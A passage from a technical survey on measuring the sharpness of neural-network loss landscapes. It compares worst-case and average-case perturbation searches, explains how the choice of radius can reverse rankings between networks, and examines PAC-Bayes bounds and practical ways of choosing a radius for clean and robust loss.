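The objection applies to any definition that doesn't specify how to divide the data into batches. But *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* defines $m$-sharpness as an average over randomly drawn batches, which has a single value, 0.033 in the example. The result for any one division is an estimate of that average. Researchers who compare networks should use the same batches for all of them. Reshuffling the data a few times will show how much the values depend on the division.

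### A short search on large models

Thorough searches take a lot of compute for large models. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) studied whether more efficient training makes models more vulnerable. They measured the clean-loss sharpness of image classifiers and of language models with 7 billion parameters, for which the loss is the cross-entropy of the next token (a word or part of a word). They searched for a separate weight perturbation on each test batch and averaged the rises in loss, so their score is a form of $m$-sharpness.

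Their search starts at the trained weights and takes five steps of length 0.0002. The limit for each block of weights is 0.001, so the search can reach the edge of the allowed region only if all five steps point in the same direction. Without a random start, the search is also more likely to miss a steep direction, as in the two-weight example. They acknowledge that gradient ascent only approximates the maximum, and their values are best read as the increase in loss found by five steps of gradient ascent.

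The searches differ considerably:

| Search | Loss | Start | Gradient steps | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (training) | Clean | Trained weights | 1 | The full radius |
| Stutz and colleagues | Robust | 10 random starts | 20 | 0.1% of each layer's length |
| *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* | Clean | Random | 20 | Halved when progress stalls |
| *No Free Efficiency* | Clean | Trained weights | 5 | 0.0002 |

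### Certification by directional sharpness

Tan and colleagues want a score that lets outsiders check a model's quality without seeing its training data. They consider that worst-case sharpness takes too much computation for this, and replace it with a quantity they call directional sharpness.

The score is computed from a few further steps of SAM training, typically 5 or 10, rather than by searching for a maximum. These steps start from the trained model and use random batches of 8 or 16 examples. Each step $t$ gives a batch loss $L_t$ and a one-step sharpness estimate $s_t$, which is $\rho$ times the length of the gradient after multiplying each entry by the size of the corresponding weight. The score is the standard deviation of $\log(s_t^2/L_t)$ over the steps, with a small constant added inside the logarithm, so a low score means that the ratio stayed steady.

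Directional sharpness therefore measures how much a sharpness estimate fluctuates rather than its size. If every $s_t$ were ten times as large with the same losses, the logarithms would all shift by the same amount and the score would hardly change. The score neither estimates nor bounds worst-case sharpness.

The theory only partly supports the score. Tan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected value of $s_t^2$ stays bounded near a minimum where SAM training is stable, and that training is unstable if this value grows exponentially. They also prove that it always lies between two constant multiples of the loss. Dividing by the loss therefore removes much of the growth that would reveal instability, so the evidence for the score is mainly experimental.

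Those experiments are encouraging, though all of them used the clean loss. Across 1,152 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, directional sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the gap between test and training loss, compared with 0.60 for worst-case sharpness. It also took 0.29 seconds to compute, compared with 210 seconds for worst-case sharpness. But the worst-case figure came from the whole training set at once, so some of the difference may be due to batch size.

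They also compared a sound network with one that had the same test accuracy but was trained on data with 10% of the labels wrong. The sound network's directional sharpness was 18% of the faulty one's, while an older sharpness score was almost equal for both. But the older score was a one-step estimate on the full training set, so the result is only weak evidence of how a thorough search would have done.

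To certify the score, the model's provider would publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. Tan and colleagues estimate that this would take 89 minutes for one mid-sized image classifier, compared with about 119,000 hours to prove that the whole training run was done correctly. The proof would establish the score for a particular dataset but, as they point out, not that a low score means good generalisation.

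### Checking the search

The simplest way to check whether the search has converged is to run it for longer. If the value still rises between 20 and 100 steps, 20 steps were too few. It is worth checking every network in a comparison, because the search may converge more slowly on some than on others.

Running more restarts tests whether the result depends on the starting point. Stutz and colleagues attribute the variation in their worst-case values to training rather than to the 10 restarts, which suggests that the restarts agreed fairly well. Random starts can still all miss the same narrow peak, so it helps to add starts chosen deliberately, such as one in the direction of the largest Hessian eigenvalue. In the two-weight example, this is the $a$ direction, and a move of 0.1 along it raises the loss by 0.5, or 99% of the maximum.

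The step size needs a similar test, because steps that are too short may never reach the edge of the region and steps that are too long may jump over peaks. One can try several sizes, say from a tenth of the radius to the full radius, and keep the highest loss found for each network. If the size were tuned on only one network, the search would tend to find a higher loss for that network.

Comparing results across radii can reveal some search errors without a stronger search. A larger region contains every smaller one of the same shape, so the true worst-case loss can't fall as the radius grows. If the measured loss falls, the search at the larger radius missed a perturbation with higher loss, and the worst perturbation found at the smaller radius is a good place to restart it.

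The worst perturbation for the clean loss is also a good starting point for the search on the robust loss. If the clean and robust values for the baseline of Stutz and colleagues are mismatched because the search missed a peak, restarting it from there would reveal the peak.

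## How measured sharpness changes as the perturbation grows

Worst-case sharpness can't fall as the perturbation radius grows, but how fast it rises depends on the loss surface. The slope of the loss matters most at very small radii, and its curvature matters most at somewhat larger ones. At still larger radii, the gradient and Hessian at the trained weights predict sharpness poorly. Networks can pass through these stages at different radii, so which of two networks measures as sharper can depend on the radius.

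### Slope and curvature

Suppose the weight perturbation $v$ may have a total length of at most $\rho$. For a smooth loss, the expansion from the background section gives

$$L(w+v) - L(w) = g^\top v + \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top H v + O(\rho^3).$$

The slope term $g^\top v$ is largest when $v$ points along the gradient, where it equals $\rho\|g\|$. The curvature term is largest along the most curved direction, where it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$. Halving the radius halves the slope term but quarters the curvature term. As $\rho$ shrinks, the slope term therefore dominates unless the gradient is exactly zero:

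$$S_{\max} \approx \rho\,\|g\| \ \text{ where } g \neq 0, \qquad S_{\max} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\lambda_{\max} \ \text{ at a minimum.}$$

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* derives both limits for the clean loss, scaling each weight's perturbation by the size of the weight. It concludes that sharpness at a small radius measures different properties of the loss depending on whether the weights are close to a minimum.

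If the gradient lies along the most curved direction, a single perturbation maximises both terms, and the rise is $\rho\|g\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$. The two terms are equal at

$$\rho = \frac{2\|g\|}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

This crossover radius is still a fair guide when the gradient points elsewhere. If the loss does not curve downwards in any direction, the largest rise in the quadratic approximation lies between the larger of the two terms and their sum, so the larger term is at least half of that rise. In the two-weight example from the search section, the terms were 0.1 and 0.5, and the true rise was 0.505.

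The slope term matters in practice because trained weights are rarely at a minimum of the loss on test examples. Liu and colleagues describe the sharpness values in *No Free Efficiency* as reflecting both gradient and curvature. For small $\rho$, sharpness equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$ only when the weights are at a minimum and a single limit applies to the total length of $v$. Their search doesn't use such a limit.

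### How the radius can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A has a gradient norm of 0.01 and a largest curvature of 100, while model B has a gradient norm of 0.1 and a largest curvature of 10. In both, the gradient lies along the most curved direction. The rise is then $0.01\rho + 50\rho^2$ for A and $0.1\rho + 5\rho^2$ for B:

| Radius $\rho$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0000015 | 0.00001 |
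| 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.000105 |
| 0.002 | 0.00022 | 0.00022 |
| 0.01 | 0.0051 | 0.0015 |
| 0.1 | 0.501 | 0.06 |

At a radius of 0.001, B is nearly twice as sharp as A, but at 0.01, A is more than three times as sharp as B. Both rankings are correct, and a better search would not change either.

The crossover from slope to curvature comes at 0.0002 for A and at 0.02 for B. Between these radii, most of A's sharpness comes from curvature and most of B's from slope. The curves meet at

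$$\rho = \frac{2\,(\|g_B\| - \|g_A\|)}{\lambda_A - \lambda_B} = \frac{2 \times 0.09}{90} = 0.002.$$

If one network has a steeper slope and another has greater curvature, their sharpness ranking reverses at some perturbation radius, provided the gradients are aligned and the quadratic approximation still holds at that radius.

### Kinks in the loss

The expansion requires a smooth loss, and *A Modern Look* assumes that the loss has three derivatives. Many image classifiers break this assumption because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If a weight change pushes a unit's input across zero for some example, the slope of the loss can jump.

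Trained weights rarely lie exactly on such a kink, so the gradient and Hessian usually exist there, but neither reflects nearby kinks. Suppose the loss stays flat until a weight moves by 0.001, then rises with a slope of 10. The gradient and Hessian are both zero at the trained weight, yet the loss rises by 0.09 within a radius of 0.01. A real network has many units and many examples, so its kinks lie at many different distances. Together they can act like extra curvature that the Hessian at the trained weights does not include.

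The robust loss has a further source of kinks, because the worst input can switch suddenly as the weights change. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, assumed that the ordinary loss is smooth and proved that

$$\|\nabla L_{\text{rob}}(w_1) - \nabla L_{\text{rob}}(w_2)\| \le C_{ww}\|w_1 - w_2\| + 2\varepsilon\, C_{wx},$$

where $C_{ww}$ and $C_{wx}$ limit how quickly the gradient changes with the weights and with the inputs. The last term doesn't shrink as $w_1$ and $w_2$ approach each other, so the bound allows the gradient to jump.

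Their example has one weight $w$, one input $x = 1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{wx})$. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the worst input is 2.2 when the weight is just above zero and $-0.2$ when it is just below. The slope of the robust loss is 1.1 just above zero and $-0.1$ just below, so $w = 0$ is a V-shaped minimum. For small radii $\rho$, worst-case sharpness there is about $1.1\rho$. No value of $\lambda_{\max}$ describes this linear growth, even though the weight is at a minimum.

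Liu and colleagues also found that gradients were still sizeable at the end of adversarial training with a large $\varepsilon$. Their theory explains why this can happen. With suitable training steps, the gradient of a smooth clean loss should shrink towards zero, but for the robust loss they could only prove a limit on how often large gradients occur. The slope term may therefore still matter for the robust loss after long training.

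Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, pointed out that this bound treats the worst inputs at $w_1$ and $w_2$ as unrelated. The robust loss stays smooth if the worst input changes continuously with the weights. Whether the worst input does so depends partly on how the attack is limited. In a linear classifier with a limit on the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the worst $\delta$ changes continuously except where the weights are all zero.

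With the per-pixel limit that most experiments use, the worst $\delta$ for a linear classifier shifts every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, in a direction set by the sign of its weight. This $\delta$ stays fixed until a weight changes sign, and then the corresponding pixel jumps by $2\varepsilon$. The robust loss is smooth between these jumps. For deep networks, Kanai and colleagues found that the robust loss is locally smooth where the worst input lies strictly inside the allowed region. On the boundary, they could show smoothness only for a limit on the total length of $\delta$, so the per-pixel limit is the more likely source of kinks.

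### Why random perturbations must be much larger

A random perturbation is as likely to point down the slope as up it, so the slope term averages to zero. For a random $v$ of length $\rho$ in a network with $k$ weights, the average rise to second order is

$$S_{\text{avg}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\, \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{k}.$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so $\operatorname{tr}(H)/k$ is the mean curvature over all $k$ directions. At a minimum of the loss, a random perturbation has to be $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}\,k/\operatorname{tr}(H)}$ times as long as the worst-case one to cause the same rise in loss.

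This factor can be very large when only a few directions are steep. Suppose a network has 10 million weights, with a curvature of 1,000 in ten directions and zero in all the others. The trace is 10,000 and the mean curvature is 0.001, a millionth of $\lambda_{\max}$. A random perturbation then has to be 1,000 times as long as the worst one.

This difference can be easy to miss when a paper uses one symbol for both radii. In *A Modern Look*, $\rho$ limits the length of the whole perturbation in the worst-case formula, but in the average case it is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. The average-case limit is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2$ times a trace, without the division by $k$. Without the scaling by weight size, the average-case perturbation would have a length of about $\rho\sqrt{k}$, or roughly 3,300 times $\rho$ for a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights.

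*Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, random perturbations needed a radius roughly 100 times as large as perturbations along the gradient to reach a similar clean training loss. If the second-order formulas held at both radii, $\lambda_{\max}$ would be about 10,000 times the mean curvature. That estimate is rough, because a single gradient step may miss the worst direction and the noise was scaled to the size of each filter.

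The gap between worst-case and random perturbations is at least as large for the robust loss. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, a worst-case perturbation of relative size 0.005 raised the robust loss more than random perturbations did at any tested size below 1. Training with random perturbations flattened the loss landscape only at relative sizes of 0.6 or more, and the perturbations had to reach a size of 1 to match the flatness that adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) achieved at 0.005. Perturbations that large made the training data hard to fit, and robust test accuracy fell.

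A random perturbation of relative size 1 moves the weights far from their trained values. In millions of dimensions it is almost at right angles to the trained weights, so the perturbed weights are equal parts trained weights and noise. Average-case sharpness at such sizes measures tolerance to heavy noise, which the mean curvature at the trained weights may predict poorly.

Stutz and colleagues used a relative radius of 0.5 for average-case sharpness and 0.003 or less for worst-case sharpness. Even at the much larger radius, random perturbations raised the robust loss of their baseline by only 1.21 on average, compared with 6.48 for worst-case perturbations. Which network is flatter can also depend on the measure. Their AWP network had lower average-case sharpness than their AutoAugment network (0.35 against 0.49), but much higher worst-case sharpness.

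### Beyond the quadratic approximation

In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) examined how far the quadratic approximation holds for the clean loss. They trained three image classifiers by gradient descent until the loss had almost stopped falling, then plotted the loss along the gradient direction. In all three, the loss grew more slowly than a quadratic because the curvature was greatest near the minimum and decreased on either side. The approximation was good only in a very small region.

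Over a wider range, one network's minimum lay in a small, sharp well inside a large, flat one. The eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ describes the small well. Once the radius extends far beyond the small well's edge, that well adds only a fixed amount to the sharpness, and any further increase comes from the large one.

Zheng and colleagues describe worst-case loss as a moving maximum. In one dimension, the worst-case loss at each point is the highest loss inside a window that extends a distance $\rho$ to either side. A minimum narrower than the window disappears from the resulting curve, because a window centred on it also includes the higher losses on both sides.

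Suppose the loss is 1 everywhere except in two notches, where it drops to zero. One notch extends 0.01 to either side of its centre and the other only 0.001. At a perturbation radius of 0.05, the sharpness measured at both centres is exactly 1, although one notch is ten times as wide as the other. The two measurements can differ only at a radius below 0.01. In many dimensions, the perturbations fill a ball instead of an interval, and one steep direction is enough for that ball to include points of high loss.

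To analyse this, Zheng and colleagues modelled a minimum as an upside-down Gaussian bell with depth $A$ and width $\sigma$ in its narrowest direction. Their theorem implies that the worst-case rise from the bottom is

$$S_{\max} = A\left(1 - e^{-\rho^2/2\sigma^2}\right).$$

At small radii this is close to $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 A/\sigma^2$, the usual curvature formula. At large radii it levels off at $A$, the depth of the well. Here are the values for a narrow, shallow well and a wide, deep one:

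| Radius $\rho$ | Depth 1, width 0.01 | Depth 3, width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.00015 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 2.97 |

At the smallest radius, the narrow well is about 33 times as sharp as the wide one, but the wide well is sharper at radii of 0.1 and above. The gradient is zero at the bottom of both wells, so the slope there does not cause this reversal. At a large radius, the wide well measures as sharper only because it is deeper.

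The same effect can cause problems in training. Zheng and colleagues warn that minimising the worst-case loss over too large a radius can favour a minimum that has a much higher loss but is hardly any flatter. By their formula, when the radius is twice the width of one well, a second well half as deep gives a lower worst-case loss once it is about 24% wider than the first.

### When the network breaks down

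Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a real network's loss can keep rising as the perturbation grows, whereas the loss in a Gaussian well levels off. The search by Stutz and colleagues raised their baseline's robust loss to about 10.4, compared with 2.3 for random guessing. At a loss of 10.4, the network assigns an image's correct label a probability of about 0.00003, so at the perturbed weights it is confidently wrong on many images.

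A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. When the classifier is confidently wrong, the loss is close to the difference between the highest score and the correct label's score. If two networks make the same mistakes but one's score differences are twice as large, its loss is about twice as high. In this range, measured sharpness depends heavily on how confident the wrong answers are.

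It isn't clear how much of this rise the curvature at the trained weights could explain, because the paper gives two different relative radii for it, 0.00075 and 0.003. The baseline's $\lambda_{\max}$ was 1,990 for the clean loss, and its weights have a total length of about 33. If the robust loss were equally curved, curvature alone could raise it by at most about 0.6 at the smaller radius and about 10 at the larger. The measured rise of 6.48 is between these two limits.

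Stutz and colleagues warn that too large a radius soon produces "unreasonably high loss values", which makes networks hard to compare. In experiments with several radii, they also found that worst-case sharpness is more sensitive to the radius than average-case sharpness.

### Why dividing by the radius doesn't help

Dividing sharpness by $\rho$ or $\rho^2$ to adjust for the radius does not change how networks rank at any one radius, because it divides every network's value by the same number. It could help when comparing values measured at different radii, but only if sharpness grew as the same power of $\rho$ for every network.

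Models A and B show the problem. When the radius grows from 0.001 to 0.01, their values change as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness divided by $\rho$ | 0.06 to 0.51 | 0.105 to 0.15 |
| Sharpness divided by $\rho^2$ | 60 to 51 | 105 to 15 |

Dividing by $\rho^2$ works fairly well for A, where curvature dominates, but B's value falls by a factor of seven even though its loss surface hasn't changed. Dividing by $\rho$ works better for B but badly for A. If the gradient isn't zero, sharpness divided by $\rho^2$ grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches zero.

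At large radii, neither dividing sharpness by $\rho^2$ nor using relative radii fully corrects for perturbation size. As the radius grows from 0.001 to 0.3, sharpness divided by $\rho^2$ falls from about 4,990 to 11 for the narrow Gaussian well and from 150 to 33 for the wide one. Relative radii fail because sharpness can still grow at different rates in different networks.

Doubling the perturbation radius gives a rough idea of whether slope or curvature dominates. The rise in loss about doubles if slope dominates and about quadruples if curvature does. If the rise hardly changes, either the perturbation had already reached the rim of a loss basin or the search failed to find the higher loss further out.

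## Choosing a radius in practice

A useful radius is large enough for differences between networks to stand out from noise, but small enough that the perturbed networks still work to some degree. The right range depends on the comparison: a radius that separates fully trained networks well can be too small for following one network through training.

### Radius sweeps

Stutz and colleagues repeated their measurements at several relative radii $\xi$. They compared many trained CIFAR-10 networks to see whether the sharper ones had a higher robust test loss. They also tracked their baseline during training to see whether its sharpness rose as robust overfitting set in.

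| Measure | $\xi$ | Across finished networks | During one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.00075 | Clear relation, with a few outliers | Not tested |
| Worst-case | 0.001 | Clearer than at larger radii | Changes hard to see among fluctuations |
| Worst-case | 0.003 | More scatter | Rise visible |
| Worst-case | 0.005 | More scatter | Extreme loss values |
| Average-case | 0.25 | Clear relation | Changes hard to see among fluctuations |
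| Average-case | 0.5 | Clear relation | Rise visible |
| Average-case | 0.75 | Clear relation | No problem reported |
| Average-case | 1 | Clear relation | Not tested |

The baseline's weight vector has a length of about 33. The worst-case radii therefore allow it to move by at most 0.025 to 0.17, while the average-case radii allow about 8 to 33.

Small worst-case radii worked better for comparing networks, but a medium one worked better for comparing checkpoints within a training run. This is probably because finished networks differ much more in sharpness than neighbouring checkpoints of one network, whose weights are still fluctuating. Worst-case sharpness ranged from 0.69 to 6.48 across finished networks from different training methods, so even a small radius could separate them. The main problem with comparing networks at large radii is that two training runs of the same method can give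 quite different values.

For average-case sharpness, the relation with robust loss was visible even at the smallest radius, $\xi = 0.25$, where every network's value lay between 0 and 0.4.

Stutz and colleagues use $\xi = 0.00075$ for their table of networks, according to their set-up, and 0.003 for the training curves in the main text, according to the appendix. This difference probably explains most of the confusion about their two radii, although the appendix also quotes the baseline's value of 6.49 while discussing the larger radii.

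### Training radius and measurement radius

SAM and AWP also need a radius, which controls how strongly training favours flat regions. Researchers choose this radius based on the accuracy of the finished network, whereas a radius for measurement only has to show differences in sharpness between networks.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* varied the training radius on CIFAR-10. Relative perturbation sizes from 0.001 to 0.005 notably improved robust test accuracy for both plain adversarial training and TRADES, although the two methods did best at different values. Smaller perturbations hardly flattened the loss landscape, and larger ones made the network hard to train. A size of 0.02 gave the flattest landscape and the smallest robust generalisation gap, but the gap narrowed partly because accuracy under attack fell on the training examples, and it fell on the test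 examples too.

The upper end of the useful range is uncertain. It was 0.01 in another experiment in the AWP paper, and Stutz and colleagues also found 0.01 best after trying six sizes from 0.0005 to 0.02. The AWP paper reports 55.39% robust accuracy for its CIFAR-10 ResNet twice, once with a training radius of 0.01 and once with 0.005.

The AWP network of Stutz and colleagues was one of the outliers at the measurement radius of 0.00075, with a sharpness of 2.68, which was high for such a robust network. But it was trained at a radius of 0.01, about 13 times as large. AWP takes one step of the full length and lowers the loss at the point it reaches, so it does not directly penalise a steep rise closer to the trained weights.

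Suppose two networks, P and Q, have the same loss at their trained weights. For P, the worst-case rise in loss is 400 times the relative radius until the rise reaches 1, where it levels off. For Q, the rise is 20,000 times the square of the relative radius.

| Relative radius | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00075 | 0.30 | 0.011 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 8.00 |

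Training at a radius of 0.01 would favour P over Q, because P's worst loss at that radius is lower. But P would be about 27 times as sharp as Q when measured at a radius of 0.00075.

The rise in loss that AWP finds at a radius of 0.01 isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound on the rise at smaller radii, because its one-step search may miss the exact maximum. AWP also flattens the loss on training examples, while Stutz and colleagues measured sharpness on test examples.

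A comparison that includes such networks should therefore state the training radius of each, and should include those radii among the ones it measures.

### Does PAC-Bayes theory determine a radius?

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error that a randomly perturbed network makes on new data. The AWP paper uses it to explain why flatness should help, and the bound contains the size of the perturbation, so it might also indicate which size to use. The argument has six steps:

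1. Measure loss by robust error $R$, which lies between 0 and 1. The argument does not cover cross-entropy, which has no upper limit.
2. Before seeing the data, choose a "prior" distribution over weights. Here it is a Gaussian centred on zero, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight.
3. Add Gaussian noise $u$ to the trained weights $w$, with the same $\sigma$ for each weight.
4. Apply the theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples,

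$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[R_{\text{new}}(w+u)\big] \le R(w) + \Big\{\mathbb{E}_u\big[R(w+u)\big] - R(w)\Big\} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(2n/\delta)}{n}} .$$

5. Set $\sigma = \alpha\|w\|$ for a fixed $\alpha$. The last term, the complexity term, is then a constant, and only the sharpness term in braces depends on the landscape.
6. Replace the average over $u$ by the worst case, which is at least as large. Training against worst-case weight perturbations then lowers an upper limit on the sharpness term.

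KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of the perturbed weights is from the prior.

Step 5 conflicts with step 2, because $\|w\|$ is unknown before training. The usual fix is to list possible values of $\sigma$ in advance, which adds only a small penalty. Step 6 is also loose. Gaussian noise has no size limit, so a worst case over a finite region covers almost all of the noise, but not all of it. The theorem itself also contains average-case sharpness, which can be tiny at a radius where worst-case sharpness is large.

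The more serious problem is the size of the complexity term. A constant term still has to be small if the bound is to give any information. For two Gaussians with the same $\sigma$,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2\alpha^2}.$$

The AWP paper prints $1/(2\alpha)$ instead, which is too small whenever $\alpha$ is below 1.

To see how much this matters, take a network with $k = 11$ million weights, about the size of a ResNet-18, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training examples. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{k}$. For a total relative size of $\xi = 0.005$,

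$$\alpha = \frac{\xi}{\sqrt{k}} = \frac{0.005}{3{,}317} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The noise on each weight is then about 1.5 millionths of the length of the weight vector. The KL divergence is $2.2 \times 10^{11}$, which makes the complexity term about 8,390. Robust error cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information.

A better choice of prior helps, but not enough. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) uses a tighter bound, with the complexity term $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL} + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta))/2n}$, and lets the prior's width differ from the noise's. If every weight gets the same noise and the prior's width minimizes KL, then $\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{k}{2}\ln(1 + 1/\xi^2)$.

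| Version of the bound | KL | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|
| With $1/(2\alpha)$, as printed | $3.3 \times 10^5$ | 10.3 |
| With $1/(2\alpha^2)$ | $2.2 \times 10^{11}$ | 8,390 |
| Tighter bound, best prior width | $5.8 \times 10^7$ | 24 |

Minimising the bound does not give a sensible radius either. Doubling $\xi$ from 0.005 to 0.01 halves the corrected complexity term from 8,390 to about 4,195, while the error can rise by at most 1. Adding more noise therefore keeps lowering the bound. The complexity term falls to 1 only when the noise vector is about 42 times as long as the weight vector, or about 7 times with the tighter bound, and noise of either size would leave hardly anything of the trained network.

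The benchmark by Nakai and colleagues suggests that the complexity term can also make a score less useful. They tested many clean-loss measures on networks trained on CIFAR-10, scoring each by how well it ranked the networks' train–test gaps when only one training setting changed. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The largest loss increase among random perturbations scaled to each weight scored 0.17. A full PAC-Bayes bound, which includes the complexity term, scored $-0.04$ with the same kind of noise. The bound also uses error rate instead of loss, so the complexity term may not account for the whole drop.

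### Measuring the whole curve

One alternative is to measure sharpness at many radii and compare the curves. In *Enhancing generalization in high-energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks*, Rothen, Klein and colleagues (2025) call one minimum sharper than another only if its expected loss increase is higher at every perturbation size. By this definition, neither network is sharper overall if their curves cross, which is fair because their ranking depends on the radius.

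One study tested small classifiers of about 88,000 weights that distinguish Higgs boson decays from other particle jets. For each classifier, it ran projected gradient ascent on the weights, plotted the clean loss after every step, and shifted the curve to start at zero. The loss rose more slowly for networks trained with SAM, or with a variant that perturbs only some of the weights, than for normally trained ones.

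This shortcut needs only one search per network, but its curve only approximates worst-case sharpness as a function of radius. The horizontal axis counts steps, and the same number of steps can take two networks different distances from their trained weights. The path to the worst point at a large radius also might not pass through the worst points at smaller radii. A separate search at each radius avoids both problems.

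Rothen and colleagues also assume that a lower worst-case curve implies a lower average-case curve, which was not true for the AWP and AutoAugment networks of Stutz and colleagues.

### Fixing the rise instead of the radius

Another option is to choose a rise in loss $c$ and find the smallest radius that causes it:

$$r_c = \min\{\, r : S_{\max}(r) \ge c \,\}.$$

A small $r_c$ means a sharp network. Measuring sharpness by $r_c$ is close to the original approach of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. True worst-case sharpness never falls as the radius grows, so the search for $r_c$ can start with a wide range of radii and halve it repeatedly, which narrows the range about a thousandfold in ten steps.

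Using the radius at which the loss rises by a set threshold allows networks to be compared at the same rise in loss. With a fixed radius, one network may have barely changed while another is confidently wrong on most images. A threshold of, say, 0.1 is also easier to interpret than a relative radius of 0.00075. However, if the rise in loss levels off below the threshold, no radius will reach it.

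The choice of threshold can still decide the ranking. Models A and B from the previous section, with rises of $0.01\rho + 50\rho^2$ and $0.1\rho + 5\rho^2$, give these radii:

| Rise $c$ | Model A | Model B | Sharper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0013 | 0.00095 | B |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.036 | A |

If the search is too weak to find the worst direction, it overestimates $r_c$ and makes the network look flatter than it is. Critical sharpness, a related quantity based on the size of a training step, belongs with the comparison of training stages.

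### Taking the maximum over a grid of radii

Taking the highest sharpness over several radii would achieve nothing, because with an exact search it would always be the value at the largest radius. Nakai and colleagues instead divide by the radius first. Their "adaptive sharpness" is

$$\max_j \frac{S(\rho_j)}{\rho_j},$$

where the radii $\rho_j$ are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and $S$ is the average rise in clean loss after one gradient step per batch. They want a summary that depends less on any single radius.

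Taking the maximum ratio of loss increase to radius over a grid of radii works well if the loss levels off within the grid. For a Gaussian well of depth $A$ and width $\sigma$, the ratio peaks at a radius of about $1.6\sigma$, where it equals $0.45A/\sigma$, so the radius used is proportional to the well's width. The peak ratio is 45 for the narrow well from the previous section, with depth 1 and width 0.01, and 13.5 for the wide one, with depth 3 and width 0.1.

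For a loss that keeps curving upwards, the score still depends on the grid. If the gradient lies along the most curved direction, the ratio is $\|g\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\rho$, which is highest at the largest radius. Model A scores 0.06 and model B 0.105 on a grid that ends at 0.001, but A scores 5.01 and B 0.6 on one that ends at 0.1.

The benchmark gives mixed results. It scored both measures by how well they ranked the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on three kinds of test images, again changing one training setting at a time:

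| Test images | One fixed radius | Maximum over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.125 | 0.194 |
| Corrupted, for example by blur or noise | 0.190 | 0.143 |
| Sequences of small changes | 0.292 | 0.237 |

Averaged over three architectures, the grid did better on clean images and worse on altered ones. When Nakai and colleagues pooled all runs, the grid did better on all three, but pooling also mixes in the effects of other settings. The benchmark did not include attacks on the inputs, so its results are only weak evidence about the robust loss.

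### A trade-off for binary networks

Tran (2026), in *Navigating the Boolean Hypercube*, derives a formula for the best radius. It applies to the clean loss of networks whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$. The radius is the number of weights $b$ that an adversary may flip. The formula comes from a PAC-Bayes bound in which the worst-case loss rises with $b$, while the complexity term falls because the bound covers a larger set of networks.

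If $b$ flips raise the loss by at most $Cb^p$, with $p > 1$, the best number is approximately

$$b^* \approx \left(\frac{\ln k}{2Cp\sqrt{2nk\ln 2}}\right)^{1/(p-1)}$$

for $k$ weights and $n$ training examples. At this point, one more flip costs as much in worst-case loss as it saves in complexity. If $p \le 1$, no such balance exists, and the best value lies at one end of the allowed range.

With 11 million weights and 50,000 examples, each extra flip lowers the complexity term by only about 0.000009. The whole term is about 8.7, and 500 flips lower it by less than 0.005. If $p = 2$, the formula selects 500 flips only when the worst 500 flips raise the loss by no more than about 0.0023. Tran acknowledges that the bound is uninformative when the network has many more weights than training examples.

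Tran therefore also gives a bound whose prior comes from a network trained on part of the data. This bound can be informative if few weights differ between that network and the final one. But its complexity term depends on the number of differing weights and no longer on $b$, so the bound does not determine a radius directly.

Tran's experiments are more useful here than the formula. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest with training radii of 100 to 500 flips. At 10,000 flips, accuracy fell below that of the standard binary training method, although the neighbourhood was flattest by one of Tran's measures. AWP showed the same pattern at a radius of 0.02.

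The useful range of perturbation sizes is also close to AWP's. Flipping $b$ of $k$ binary weights moves the weight vector by $2\sqrt{b/k}$ times its length. In a network of 11 million weights, 100 to 500 flips correspond to relative sizes of 0.006 to 0.013, and 10,000 flips to 0.06. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the networks, losses and training methods all differ.

### A short protocol

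No formula yet gives a radius for the robust loss, so researchers have to choose one by experiment and report enough detail for others to judge the choice.

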